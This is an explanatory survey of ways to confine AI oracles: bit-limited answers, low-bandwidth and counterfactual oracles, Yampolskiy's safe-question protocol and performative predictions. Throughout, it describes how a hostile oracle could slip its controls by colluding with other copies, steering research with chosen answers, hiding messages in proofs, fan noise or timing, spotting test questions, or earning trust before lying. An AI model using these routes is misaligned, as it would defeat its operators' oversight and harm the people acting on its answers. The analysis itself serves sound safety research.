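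## Restricting the oracle to short answers

Even the slowed-down models in the persuasion experiments wrote about 55 words per reply, but an oracle's operators could allow it far less. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered throttling, or limiting how much information each answer can carry. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" gives its operators at most about 1.6 bits per answer. One that states a probability to three decimal places has 1,001 possible answers, from 0.000 to 1.000, which is about 10 bits.

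A one-word answer is too short for the methods that worked in those experiments, such as making a dozen factual claims or telling a story about patients who will die while the operators hesitate. But it is also too short to give reasons. A doctor who reads "yes" has no argument to check, so she must either trust the oracle or settle the question some other way.

### Many short answers

Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that people could split a complex question into many simple ones, whose answers together would carry as much information as one long answer. Suppose engineers want a design whose description takes 40,000 characters, or about fifteen pages. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because a reader can partly predict each letter from the ones before it. The description therefore contains about 40,000 bits, which the oracle could convey in about 40,000 yes-or-no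 answers.

| Allowed answers | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for the design | Time at one answer a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 40,000 | 28 days |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.58 | about 25,200 | 17.5 days |
| A probability to three decimal places | 9.97 | about 4,000 | 2.8 days |

The limit only makes the engineers wait longer. After 28 days of yes-or-no answers, they have the same 40,000-bit design, and it is as dangerous as if the oracle had printed it in a second. Lampson's capacity limits protect a customer who stops using the service before much has leaked, but the engineers will keep asking until they have the whole design.

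Operators could forbid questions such as "Is the next bit a 1?", which nobody would ask except to get around the limit. Ordinary research is harder to police. A chemist designing a drug might ask whether the molecule should have a longer side chain, then whether it should contain fluorine, basing each question on the last answer. If every answer halves the number of candidates, thirty questions narrow a billion molecules to one, so the oracle has in effect designed the drug.

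Armstrong and colleagues also noticed that an oracle could steer research with a run of "undetermined" replies. If a laboratory asks about twenty possible treatments and drops every one that gets no clear answer, the oracle could reply "undetermined" to nineteen of them and leave only the treatment the oracle prefers. People may eventually catch a false "yes" or "no" by running the experiment. They are much less likely to catch a false "undetermined", because they would have to know what the oracle could work out. Operators could remove this option, but then an honest oracle would have to guess whenever it didn't know.

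### How few bits it takes to be specific

Even an oracle that answers only a few dozen questions can give very specific information. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers carry 33 bits, which can distinguish about 8.6 billion possibilities, enough to single out any person alive. A shortened web link with seven characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, carries about 42 bits and can lead to a text of any length.

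Short answers can be this specific because the reader already has the rest of the information. A 10-bit answer can pick one chemical from a catalogue of 1,024, but it can't describe a new one. Throttling is therefore a good defence against complicated new things, such as a design nobody could have produced without the oracle, as long as the operators don't assemble one from many answers. It is a poor defence if something dangerous is already within the reader's reach. This also means that nobody can tell from the message alone how short it has to be to be safe.

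In *Covert Channels* (1994), the computer-security researchers Moskowitz and Kang criticised the practice of judging a leak only by its capacity, the long-run rate at which it can carry information. They described a channel that sends its first bit in one tick of a clock and takes twice as long for each bit after that. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate n/(2ⁿ − 1) falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and the capacity is zero. Yet the channel delivers a 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a millionth of a second, it delivers the 33 bits that identify a person in under two and a half hours. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" that also considers how long a message is and how accurately it arrives.

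Operators should therefore limit the total information in an oracle's answers as well as the rate. But a total low enough to be safe would also rule out the long projects people most want help with.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) developed throttling into a more precise proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators have judged safe in advance.

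They began with a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and its box is perfect, so it can affect the world only through its answers. It picks one output and then receives a reward. At least one possible output, which they call e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore choose e. A low-bandwidth oracle can't escape this way because it has to choose from a list L that doesn't contain e.

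Safety then depends entirely on keeping e off the list. For operators who want general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. They don't provide a way to measure K, and it would change with whatever the operators had available. They consider it highly unlikely that a plain "yes" or "no" would get an oracle released. That is plausible, but release is the only disaster in their model. The hospital with a dangerous drug ready to ship could kill its patients by acting on a one-bit answer, even if the oracle stayed in its box.

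The list is also part of the question. If L contains the companies on a stock exchange, the operators can ask which stock will do best over the next week by choosing a suitable reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest R(o) = (|L| − r(o))/(|L| − 1), where o is the company the oracle names, |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the company's rank at the end of the week. With 1,000 companies, the reward is 1 for naming the best performer, about a half for the 500th and 0 for the worst. The operators could even score answers by their own impressions, since a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what they wanted without an explicit rule.

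People read and act on a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they know the outcome, so the oracle can earn a reward by making its own prediction come true. The counterfactual oracle, the other design in the same paper, avoids this problem by earning rewards only when nobody reads its answer. For low-bandwidth oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the oracle says, or at least questions that are "top answer preserving". A question is top answer preserving if the answer o′ that maximises the expected reward after a blank answer, E(R(o′) | o = ∅), also maximises the expected reward after the oracle has answered normally, E(R(o′)).

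For example, suppose that if the oracle stayed silent, company A's stock would rise 5% and company B's would rise 3%. If investors add one percentage point to whichever company the oracle names, naming B raises it only to 4%. A still rises more, so the question is top answer preserving. If investors add four points, naming B raises it to 7%, so whichever company the oracle names will rise more. Both answers would then earn the full reward, which gives the oracle no reason to prefer A, the company that would have risen more without its answer, and it could instead choose whichever company was more likely to build it a bigger computer.

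To know whether a question is safe in this sense, the operators have to know whether the reaction to an answer is larger than the gap between the leading candidates. They can't know the gap in advance, or they would already have the answer. They can make the reaction smaller by acting quietly, but that doesn't work for a question about public policy, where people want the answer in order to change what happens.

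### Answers that combine

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the reward to be episodic, so that the oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but lead to its release when combined. It might also tell the truth for months to win its operators' trust, then lie once when it would matter most.

The list is a physical restriction that holds whatever the oracle's goals are. The episodic reward works only if it is the oracle's sole goal, and designers can't guarantee this by choosing when to give rewards. In the discussion of a contest that Armstrong later ran, one participant objected to inferring how a trained system will behave from which behaviour would earn it a high reward. Training might produce a system with other goals that happened to lead to high rewards. So operators can limit a single answer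 by capability control, but to keep many answers safe in combination they also have to rely on motivation selection.

The same problem arises if the operators use several oracles. Suppose they are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages, and all 32 may be harmless. But the operators will read the two halves together, as one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible 10-bit messages. They haven't checked any of these, and one might be dangerous.

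Suppose each oracle earns a reward r, less than 1, for a correct joint answer, 1 for release, and nothing if one gives an honest half and the other a dangerous half. If an oracle believes that the other will collude with probability q, its expected reward is q for colluding and r(1 − q) for answering honestly. It should therefore collude whenever q is greater than r/(1 + r), a threshold that is always below one half. Two copies of the same program might well expect each other to make the same choice, even if they could never communicate.

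Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the operators can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half of the answer before they ask for the second. This works only if they can test the first half on its own. If one of 1,024 lamps wired in series has failed, the first 5 bits can name a group of 32, and an engineer can replace that group and see whether the rest light up. If the answer is the combination of a safe, nobody can test half of it. The 40,000-bit design is probably more like the combination, since engineers can rarely test the first half of a machine without the second.

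### What operators could ask

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 in prizes for safe, useful questions to put to either of the two designs. He acknowledged that safety limits operators, who can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify their terms. To show what was still possible, he imagined a funder choosing among a million projects on AI safety. The oracle names a team, the funder picks another at random, and both work for a year. The oracle gets its reward if the funder judges that the team it named did better.

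This method lets the oracle answer a question that has no obvious correct answer, but each 20-bit answer takes a year and requires funding a second team that nobody recommended. A team better than only 60% of the others would still earn the reward about 60% of the time, so telling an excellent oracle from a mediocre one would take many years.

The judges may also favour a team because they know the oracle chose it. One entrant tried to prevent this by having the oracle secretly rank a million experiments. A simple program would pick three at random, scientists would carry them out, and experts would rank the results. The oracle would score only if its ranking of those three matched the experts'. Only then would people see the ten experiments it ranked highest, in random order. This removes the bias, but a list of ten experiments out of a million carries about 178 bits, roughly nine times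 as many as the name of one team.

People entered questions with lists of possible answers that varied widely in size. The table shows the sizes for some of these questions and for two of Armstrong's own examples. The entries didn't specify most of these sizes, so the figures in bits are illustrations.

| Question | Possible answers | Approximate bits | A bad result from a hostile answer |
|---|---|---|---|
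| Which friend will surprise me most? | 8 friends | 3 | The questioner watches the wrong friend |
| Which criticism of this plan should we think about? | 64 criticisms | 6 | A fatal flaw goes unnoticed |
| Which team should we fund? | 1 million teams | 20 | A bad team gets a year's money |
| Where is the worst bug in this program? | 1 million lines, 4 types of bug | 22 | Experts search the wrong code |
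| Where is the worst crime in progress? | Every 10-metre square of land on Earth | 40 | Police search an innocent person's home |
| Which neighbourhoods should we evacuate? | Every combination of 100 neighbourhoods | 100 | People stay in the path of a disaster |

The evacuation question has about 10³⁰ possible answers, because the oracle may name any combination of the hundred neighbourhoods. Nobody could check those answers one by one, so the operators would need some general reason to believe that all of them were safe.

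In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong (2020) split the prize for the best low-bandwidth question between two very different proposals, Wei_Dai's crime question and William_S's criticism question. Wei_Dai wrote that predicting crimes could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to reduce risks to human survival. Although this question shared the low-bandwidth prize, its answer can be longer than the 33 bits needed to identify any person on Earth, and it leads directly to a search.

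The criticism question is much safer. People list possible problems with a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one, and the people pick another at random. They then consider both and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. Suppose exactly one of 64 criticisms exposes a fatal flaw. Two random picks would include it about 3% of the time. A hostile oracle could avoid it and reduce the chance to about 1.6%, while an honest and capable one would find it every time. The operators have little to lose by asking, provided they don't dismiss the other 62 criticisms because the oracle didn't pick them.

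A low-bandwidth oracle might still choose harmful options from a list that people wrote. Another of Wei_Dai's entries asked the oracle to choose the course of action with the best consequences, with judges awarding the reward later. One commenter imagined that a hostile AI was about to emerge somewhere else and that one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle might recommend a different action so that the hostile AI would take over and give the oracle the maximum reward. The operators wouldn't recognise the danger of that action because they can't see as far ahead as the oracle. A shorter episode would help by settling the reward before a takeover could affect it, but the judges would then see fewer of the consequences they had asked about.

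### Why a limit on information is not a limit on harm

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains more generally why limiting information may not limit harm. It returns to Lampson's service program, which sees a customer's private data and sends a bill to the program's owner. Here the customer can't compute the bill herself and can only check that it looks roughly right. She can still limit the leak, since the owner can learn no more than the channel's capacity times the number of messages. But she can't tell from this limit which bits may escape.

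An ordinary program has no reason to choose the most damaging bits to leak. Schroeder de Witt considers a service and an owner that can both reason strategically. They may share Schelling points, options that stand out so clearly that people settle on them without discussion, as two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station at noon. If both parties can see that the most valuable fact about a customer is whether she is insolvent, the service can report it in one bit, without using any of the channel to indicate which fact it is reporting. He calls this difficulty the strategic confinement problem.

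This may sound like ordinary data compression, in which two parties use a shared codebook to shorten their messages. Schroeder de Witt accepts the comparison but says that it misses the point, because a strategic sender chooses what to keep according to how much damage it will do. He also acknowledges that information theorists had already weighted leaks by their value to an adversary. His addition is to apply the idea to confinement and to ask when a limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm. He gives three conditions, any one of which is enough:

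- The sender is not strategic, so it has no tendency to pick out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity of the channel is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact. Entropy is the average information, in bits, that someone gains by learning the answer.

The capacity condition is easy to meet when the owner needs the customer's complete accounts to harm her, but much harder when a single fact is enough. If a customer is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent, the entropy of that fact is one bit. If one customer in a hundred has received a certain diagnosis, the entropy of whether she has received it is only about 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always "no". To protect the diagnosis by meeting the capacity condition, she would have to reduce the leak almost to nothing.

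Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to get worse as AI systems improve. He thinks monitors will find more channels and narrow them further, but that senders will do more damage with whatever capacity is left. He argues for this in principle and doesn't measure either effect. It isn't obvious that senders must gain more, since a better monitor might also help a customer work out which facts are dangerous and withhold them from the service.

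### One oracle and an unwitting reader

In this argument, two strategic parties cooperate against a third. That describes the pair of 5-bit oracles well, since they have to settle on the same dangerous message without communicating. It describes a single oracle less well, because the oracle's reader is the person it might harm, and she isn't looking for a secret signal. If the oracle hid a message in the last digit of a probability, she would read that digit as part of the probability.

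An unwitting reader therefore protects against codes only as long as nobody else reads the answers. If the operators publish them, an accomplice or another AI system could decode a message the operators missed. Long answers offer many places to hide such a message. During Armstrong's contest, some people proposed asking an oracle only for mathematical proofs, and one participant replied that it would be easy to hide messages in a correct proof by adding unnecessary steps. Another entrant, Gurkenglas, suggested accepting only the shortest proof, which would remove most of the room for hidden messages. A yes-or-no answer leaves no such room if the correct answer can be checked.

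However, the oracle doesn't need a code to harm its reader. When the hospital asks which drug to use, the oracle can rely on the doctors' own rule for responding to its answer, in place of the knowledge that Schroeder de Witt's two conspirators share. The rule is easier to exploit because the doctors don't know the oracle's purpose.

Reducing the capacity of the oracle's output can't solve this either, since a single bit is enough to choose a disastrous action. The only remaining condition of the three is that the oracle isn't strategic. An oracle that is merely mistaken is unlikely to choose the one terrible option among many harmless ones.

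Schroeder de Witt concludes that a security argument has to consider which actions remain possible after any message that might get through, and how bad the worst of them could be. This is difficult for his customer, because she controls neither the service nor its owner. An oracle's operators are in a better position because they can limit their own actions in advance.

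## Choosing among options that people could have found themselves

Operators can limit their own actions by asking an oracle only about things they were ready to do anyway. Yampolskiy built his 2012 protocol on this idea. He defined a safe question as one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence, in a passage that the LessWrong discussion *link ai boxing is news somehow* quotes. People write the question and its possible answers, a group of experts can review it, and the AI picks an answer. Yampolskiy rejected open-ended questions because they would give the AI opportunities for social engineering.

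He also wanted unintelligent programs, with no option to release the AI, to handle all supervision, maintenance and interaction. One participant in the discussion objected that an unintelligent program can be gamed too. That is true of a program that has to interpret long messages, but builders can thoroughly check one that accepts only "first" or "second" and discards everything else.

Yampolskiy's example is a scientist who has two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years of hard work to develop and test without the AI, and she thinks they are about equally likely to work. She asks the AI which to try first. He gave three reasons for calling this question safe:

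- Each possible answer is equally likely to be correct.
- A person could answer the question without the AI, so asking it speeds up progress but doesn't change the outcome. He compared this to having a "very lucky multiple choice guesser".
- The answer fits in a single bit, which makes it hard to hide any other message in it.

### How much time the oracle can save or waste

Suppose exactly one of the two cures works. If the scientist guesses which to try first, she is equally likely to find the working cure after three years or six, so she waits 4.5 years on average. She waits three years if a truthful oracle tells her which cure works, and six if a hostile oracle sends her to the wrong one first.

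The oracle can therefore waste as much time as it can save, which undermines the second reason. Yampolskiy recognised that a wrong choice would delay the cure by three years, but he treated the outcome as the same because humanity would get the cure in the end, even though patients who died in the meantime would not. If the disease kills 100,000 people a year, a truthful oracle saves an average of 150,000 lives compared with guessing, and a hostile one causes an average of 150,000 more deaths.

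His first reason the question is worth asking is that the cures are equally likely to be right, so the scientist has no useful opinion to give up. If she already thought one cure had an 80% chance of being right, she would try it first and wait 3.6 years on average. A truthful oracle would save her about seven months, while a hostile one would delay her by 2.4 years, so she would have to be more than 80% sure of its honesty before following its advice. With equal odds, she only has to be more than 50% sure.

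The same reasoning works for a longer list. If exactly one of n candidates works and each takes three years to test, the scientist without an oracle will on average find it at position (n + 1)/2, after 3(n + 1)/2 years. With a truthful oracle, she still finds it in three years. A hostile oracle that ranks the whole list can put the working cure last, so she waits 3n years.

| Candidates | Guessing | Truthful oracle | Hostile oracle, followed to the end | Hostile oracle, ignored after one failure |
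|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 16.5 years | 3 years | 30 years | 18 years |
| 100 | 151.5 years | 3 years | 300 years | 153 years |
| n | 3(n + 1)/2 | 3 | 3n | 3(n + 2)/2 |

If she follows the ranking to the end, she can gain or lose at most 3(n − 1)/2 years. This maximum grows with the list, from 1.5 years with two candidates to 148.5 with a hundred.

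But she can stop following it after the first failure. Since exactly one candidate works, that failure proves that the oracle was wrong, and she can try the others in random order. A hostile oracle then delays her by only 1.5 years compared with guessing, however long the list is, while a truthful one saves her as much time as before. With ten candidates, this policy beats guessing if she thinks the oracle has more than a 10% chance of being truthful. The policy requires her to stop listening after one mistake, even an honest one.

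These figures also apply only if she has to test the cures one at a time. With enough money, she could test both at once and have the answer in three years without asking anyone. The oracle would then save her the cost of a trial instead of time.

### Every option has to be acceptable

The loss in this example is limited because the scientist was willing to try either cure first. Yampolskiy's definition doesn't guarantee this, since it depends on whether people could find the answer, not on what they would do with it. Virologists could work out without an AI which of two strains spreads faster. They might think the odds were even, and the answer would take one bit. All three of his reasons apply, yet the answer could help someone build a weapon. The loss is limited only if the operators could accept every option, as the hospital could with drugs A and B.

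People may not know enough to judge the options. Suppose a scientist asks an oracle which of two drugs cures a disease, when in fact both do, so whichever she tests first will go into use. One of them kills 2% of its patients ten years later, which a three-year trial can't detect. If a million people take the drug she picks, guessing leads to 10,000 deaths on average, while a hostile oracle that names the deadly drug causes 20,000. Knowing that the oracle is truthful is only partly reassuring, because she asked which drug works and either answer would be true.

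A longer list gives a hostile oracle more chances to find a hidden defect. Suppose each option independently has a 1% chance of containing a defect that nobody has noticed. Someone who picks at random runs a 1% risk however long the list is. A hostile oracle that can recognise the defects will pick a defective option whenever there is one, which happens about 2% of the time with two options, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If experts removed nine out of ten defective options in advance, the risk with a hundred options would fall to about 10%, still ten times the risk of picking at random from the original list.

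Reviewing the options also has to be much easier than answering the question, or the experts might as well answer it themselves. Drug development partly meets this condition, because researchers usually check a drug's safety in a small group before running a large trial of how well it works. But small trials miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial with 100 volunteers has only about a 10% chance of including anyone it harms.

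The limit can also fail when the order of discovery matters. Yampolskiy assumed that the scientist would try the second cure if the first one failed, but her funder might give up after the first failure. If there is a 40% chance of that, guessing leads to a cure 80% of the time. A truthful oracle raises this to 100% and a hostile one lowers it to 60%, so a wrong answer can prevent the cure instead of just delaying it.

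In other cases, people will make both discoveries, but one is dangerous without the other. A laboratory might be choosing whether to first develop a cheap method of making new viruses or a fast method of making vaccines against them. It will have both in six years either way. If it develops the virus method first, people may be exposed to new viruses for three years before the vaccine method exists. An expert who reviewed each project separately could approve both without noticing the danger of developing the virus method first.

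In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute asked forum readers for suggestions. One reader called the request "a really bad question" because safety also depends on the oracle's design and goals, what it knows, how people contain it and what they do with its answers. For example, asking which drug to test first is much more dangerous if the company plans to sell the drug before the trial ends. Yampolskiy's experts would therefore have to review the plan for using the answer as well as the question's wording.

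Another participant suggested starting with questions whose answers people already know, because the oracle couldn't tell a test from a real request. Safe questions are well suited to this, since people can answer them without the oracle. The scientist could mix one real question with nine about old pairs of drugs whose trial results nobody has published. An oracle that chose one of the ten at random to lie about would have a 90% chance of being caught. But if it could work out which question was real, it could answer the nine tests correctly and lie on the real one.

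### What a list of known options leaves out

If nobody has thought of the right cure, an oracle restricted to the scientist's list can't suggest it. She could add "none of these" as an answer, and if ten candidates were all useless, a truthful oracle would save her 30 years of work. But a hostile oracle could use the same answer to make her abandon a list that included a cure, much as it could steer research by replying "undetermined".

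*The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, imagines a different restriction, under which a genie can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that settles the question for any competent person, whether or not they trust the genie. ("NP" is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find.) Its answers can be up to 1,000 characters of plain English. Such a genie could help people find something nobody had thought of, as long as they could recognise it once they saw it. Yampolskiy's rule excludes that kind of help, but it spares his scientist from reading a paragraph written by something that may want to manipulate her.

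Yampolskiy's definition also sets no limit on how long people may take to find the answer. A chemist could list a billion molecules and ask which one cures a disease. In principle, people could test them all, so the question might count as safe. But at three years per test, finding the cure by testing one molecule at a time would take about 1.5 billion years on average, and nobody could review the list beforehand. An oracle that picked the right molecule would have made a discovery that people were never going to make. So the difference between speeding up a search and supplying a new idea is a matter of degree and depends on how long the search would otherwise take.

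The participant who criticised the unintelligent programs raised this problem more generally, doubting that anyone could construct a non-trivial question with two equally likely answers that people could work out independently. That is too strong as a claim about all questions. Doctors often run trials because they don't know which of two treatments is better, and either may be acceptable. The objection applies better to the assumption in Yampolskiy's example that exactly one candidate works.

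Suppose instead that each of two drugs has an independent 10% chance of working. Both fail 81% of the time and both work 1% of the time, so the testing order affects the wait for a cure in only 18% of cases. Compared with guessing, a truthful oracle saves 1.5 years on average in those cases, or about three months over all cases. The question is still worth asking, but the answer helps much less than in Yampolskiy's version. To gain more, the scientist needs a longer list or a question she can't answer herself.

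The same participant doubted that the protocol could stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to relax the constraints "bit by bit". An oracle that can say only "first" or "second" cannot argue for this, but it could give such excellent advice that people would want more of it.

### A secure protocol in an insecure box

Yampolskiy believed that his protocol was verifiably secure against information leaks, even if the AI had a full description of it. This is a sensible standard, because a superintelligent system might work out the protocol anyway. The two-cures example meets part of this standard, since the hostile oracle in the table already knows everything about the protocol and the cures and still can't make the scientist wait more than six years.

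The claim is much harder to defend for the machine as a whole, because checking that an answer contains one bit doesn't rule out other signals leaving the computer. Yampolskiy himself gave the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send hidden signals in Morse code. The oracle can also send information through the timing of its answer. If it can reply at any second within about 17 minutes, its choice of second can carry ten more bits. Operators can mask the timing by having a simple program hold every answer until a fixed time, but the program can't stop signals from the fan.

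Limiting the oracle to such options also doesn't let people verify what it does while working out the answer. Some participants in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* worried that it might seize enormous resources to answer even a simple question. One suggested telling it to use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy. Another replied that this would be enough to create a new entity that could do the work and bring back the answer. A physical box around one computer would help only as long as the oracle couldn't escape it.

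Yampolskiy called the protocol verifiably secure in the same paper where he doubted that confinement could last. The two statements are compatible if the first is only about the communication protocol and the second is about the whole system. He also wrote that a correct implementation would essentially give humanity access to a superintelligent oracle. This is an overstatement, because people would have access only to the oracle's choices among their own ideas.

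In his survey of the same year, Yampolskiy compared confinement to a prison, which improves public safety even though some prisoners escape. He noted that nobody had mathematically proved long-term restriction to be impossible. He later became more pessimistic. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports that boxing was found unlikely to succeed and concludes that powerful AI systems are uncontainable. This conclusion doesn't affect the arithmetic of the two cures, which assumes that the box holds.

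The survey also quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who imagined someone locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought that the prisoner, given years of subjective time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The safe-question protocol blocks that route by refusing advice, but a mind that fast would still have the equivalent of three million years to look for another way out during a single three-year drug trial.

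*Catching Treacherous Turn*, a paper that lists more than 50 containment measures, argues that confinement will inevitably fail and that people should therefore use a fully capable system only a limited number of times. Such a limit would make it hard to rely on safe questions, because a question about two cures saves only 1.5 years on average even if everything goes well. Operators allowed only a few questions would have good reason to write longer lists of options, which are the hardest to review.

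## Shutting the oracle down before its answer is read

Operators can let an oracle answer freely, rather than choose from a list of options, and try to remove its incentive to slant the answer.

### Resets, time limits and indifference

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed several precautions of this kind in 2012. One, suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, is to reset the oracle after every answer so that it can't learn by trial and error which arguments move its operators. But a reset leaves the oracle's goals intact. An oracle with goals about next year's world still has a reason to steer its operators today, even though it won't remember doing so. Each fresh copy also starts with the same goals and knowledge, so it can guess what earlier copies would have said and continue their plan.

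Operators can also limit how long the oracle works on a question. This stops it from spending years making sure of its answer, but it can still slant the answer. They could instead give it a goal that expires, so that nothing after the next hour matters to it. It would then have no reason to plan to gain power over several months, but it would also have no reason to forecast next year's harvest accurately, because the harvest comes long after the goal expires.

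A third precaution is to make the oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer. It then has no reason to attract readers or put them off, but it might still prefer that anyone who does read the answer buys the oracle more computers. The indifference therefore has to cover everything that readers do, and the oracle still needs some reason to get the answer right.

The simplest way to apply this idea is to switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered and read the answer afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe, since an oracle that pursues only its own reward gains nothing from what happens after its episode ends. They also call it "totally useless". The operators have to set the reward before anyone reads the answer, when they usually can't know whether it is right, so a true forecast, a false one and a blank page all earn the same reward. If they wait to see what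 happens before rewarding the oracle, an accurate forecast earns more, but so does one that comes true only because people read it.

A few questions avoid this dilemma. If the oracle has to factor a large number, a simple program can multiply the factors together and give the reward at once. Questions about medicine or the economy rarely allow such a check.

### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle solves the problem by hiding a small share of the answers. It works as follows:

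1. The operators ask about a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random event called an erasure, E, either happens or doesn't. It has a small, fixed probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and gives the oracle a score, S(F, o).

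The reward is therefore R = I_E S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether its answer will be read or erased. If it could tell that people would read the answer, it could also tell that its reward would be zero whatever it wrote, and the design would be no better than plain shutdown. The oracle must also be unable to influence the erasure. For example, if scores are never above zero, an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so to avoid a negative score.

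S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle maximises its expected score by reporting its true expectation of F. A common choice is squared error with a minus sign, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Writing 𝔼 for an expected value, the expected score is

𝔼(S(F, o)) = −Var(F) − (𝔼(F) − o)²

The variance, Var(F), measures how uncertain F is and doesn't depend on an answer that nobody reads. The oracle can only reduce the other term, which is zero when o = 𝔼(F). Suppose a treatment will cure either 30 or 70 patients, with equal probability. An oracle that reports 50 loses 400 points either way. One that reports 70 loses nothing if 70 patients recover and 1,600 points if 30 do, which is 800 on average.

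Some scores that look just as reasonable are not proper in this sense. Suppose F is 0 with probability 60% and 100 with probability 40%, so its expectation is 40. An oracle that loses one point for each unit of error loses, on average, 48 points by reporting 40 but only 40 points by reporting 0.

With the erasure included, the expected reward is P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E). The factor P(E) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. When an erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o can't change F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting o = 𝔼(F | E), the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade the operators to open the box, because its reward is already fixed at zero if they read it.

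Unlike a low-bandwidth oracle, this one can give answers of any length. Armstrong and O'Rourke let operators ask many questions at once by adding up the scores, R = I_E(S(F₁, o₁) + … + S(F_m, o_m)). Operators can also ask for the most likely value of an uncertain quantity, along with its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke score these answers with a family of proper rules, S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is a strictly convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) and F is 1 if the value the oracle named is correct and 0 otherwise. An oracle that honestly reports probability o scores g(o) on average, so if g also increases with o, it does best by naming the most probable value. With g(o) = o², an honest oracle scores 0.36 on average for naming a diagnosis that is 60% likely, and 0.09 for one that is 30% likely.

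The erasure probability affects how quickly the oracle learns, because the oracle is scored only on erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, the operators have to ask about 100,000 questions to give it 1,000 scored examples. If half are erased, about 2,000 questions are enough, but the operators lose half of the answers.

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 128 units. It learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone read it, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read the prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company's profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure.

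The network trained only on erased episodes, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error did not fall to zero when people read the predictions, because it was forecasting what profits would be if nobody read them.

Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 without any prediction. The trained oracle predicts 6, people read the prediction, and the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The prediction is 1.8 too low, though it correctly answers the question the oracle was trained on. Each company's profit is 30% above the prediction. If every company comes up equally often, the average squared error levels off at about 19.

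A prediction x that remained true after people read it must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. If the operators had scored the oracle on answers that people read, it would have earned a perfect score by predicting 10.5, and the prediction itself would have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5. The higher profit may be welcome, but the oracle would have the same incentive if it were predicting deaths in a riot.

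People who know how investors react could correct the counterfactual answer themselves. They would read 6 and work out that the profit will be 7.8. But if they publish 7.8, investors react to that figure instead, and the profit rises to 8.88. Publishing 8.88 raises it to about 9.53, and repeated corrections approach 10.5. The correction is therefore accurate only if they keep it private.

### Scoring predictions that affect their own outcome

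Proper scoring rules assume that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. An erasure makes the assumption true by cutting the link between the answer and the world. The obvious way to get a forecast that is still accurate after operators have read it is to skip the erasures and apply a proper scoring rule to every answer, but this breaks the assumption.

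Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without that protection. They call a prediction performative if it can influence the outcome, and a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs about what will happen once the prediction is out. In the company example, 10.5 is the only fixed point. There can be several, as in their example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the prediction. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

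f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table scores these predictions and two others with the quadratic scoring rule, a version of squared error. The forecaster's score is twice the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it gave to the two outcomes.

| Printed probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
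|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

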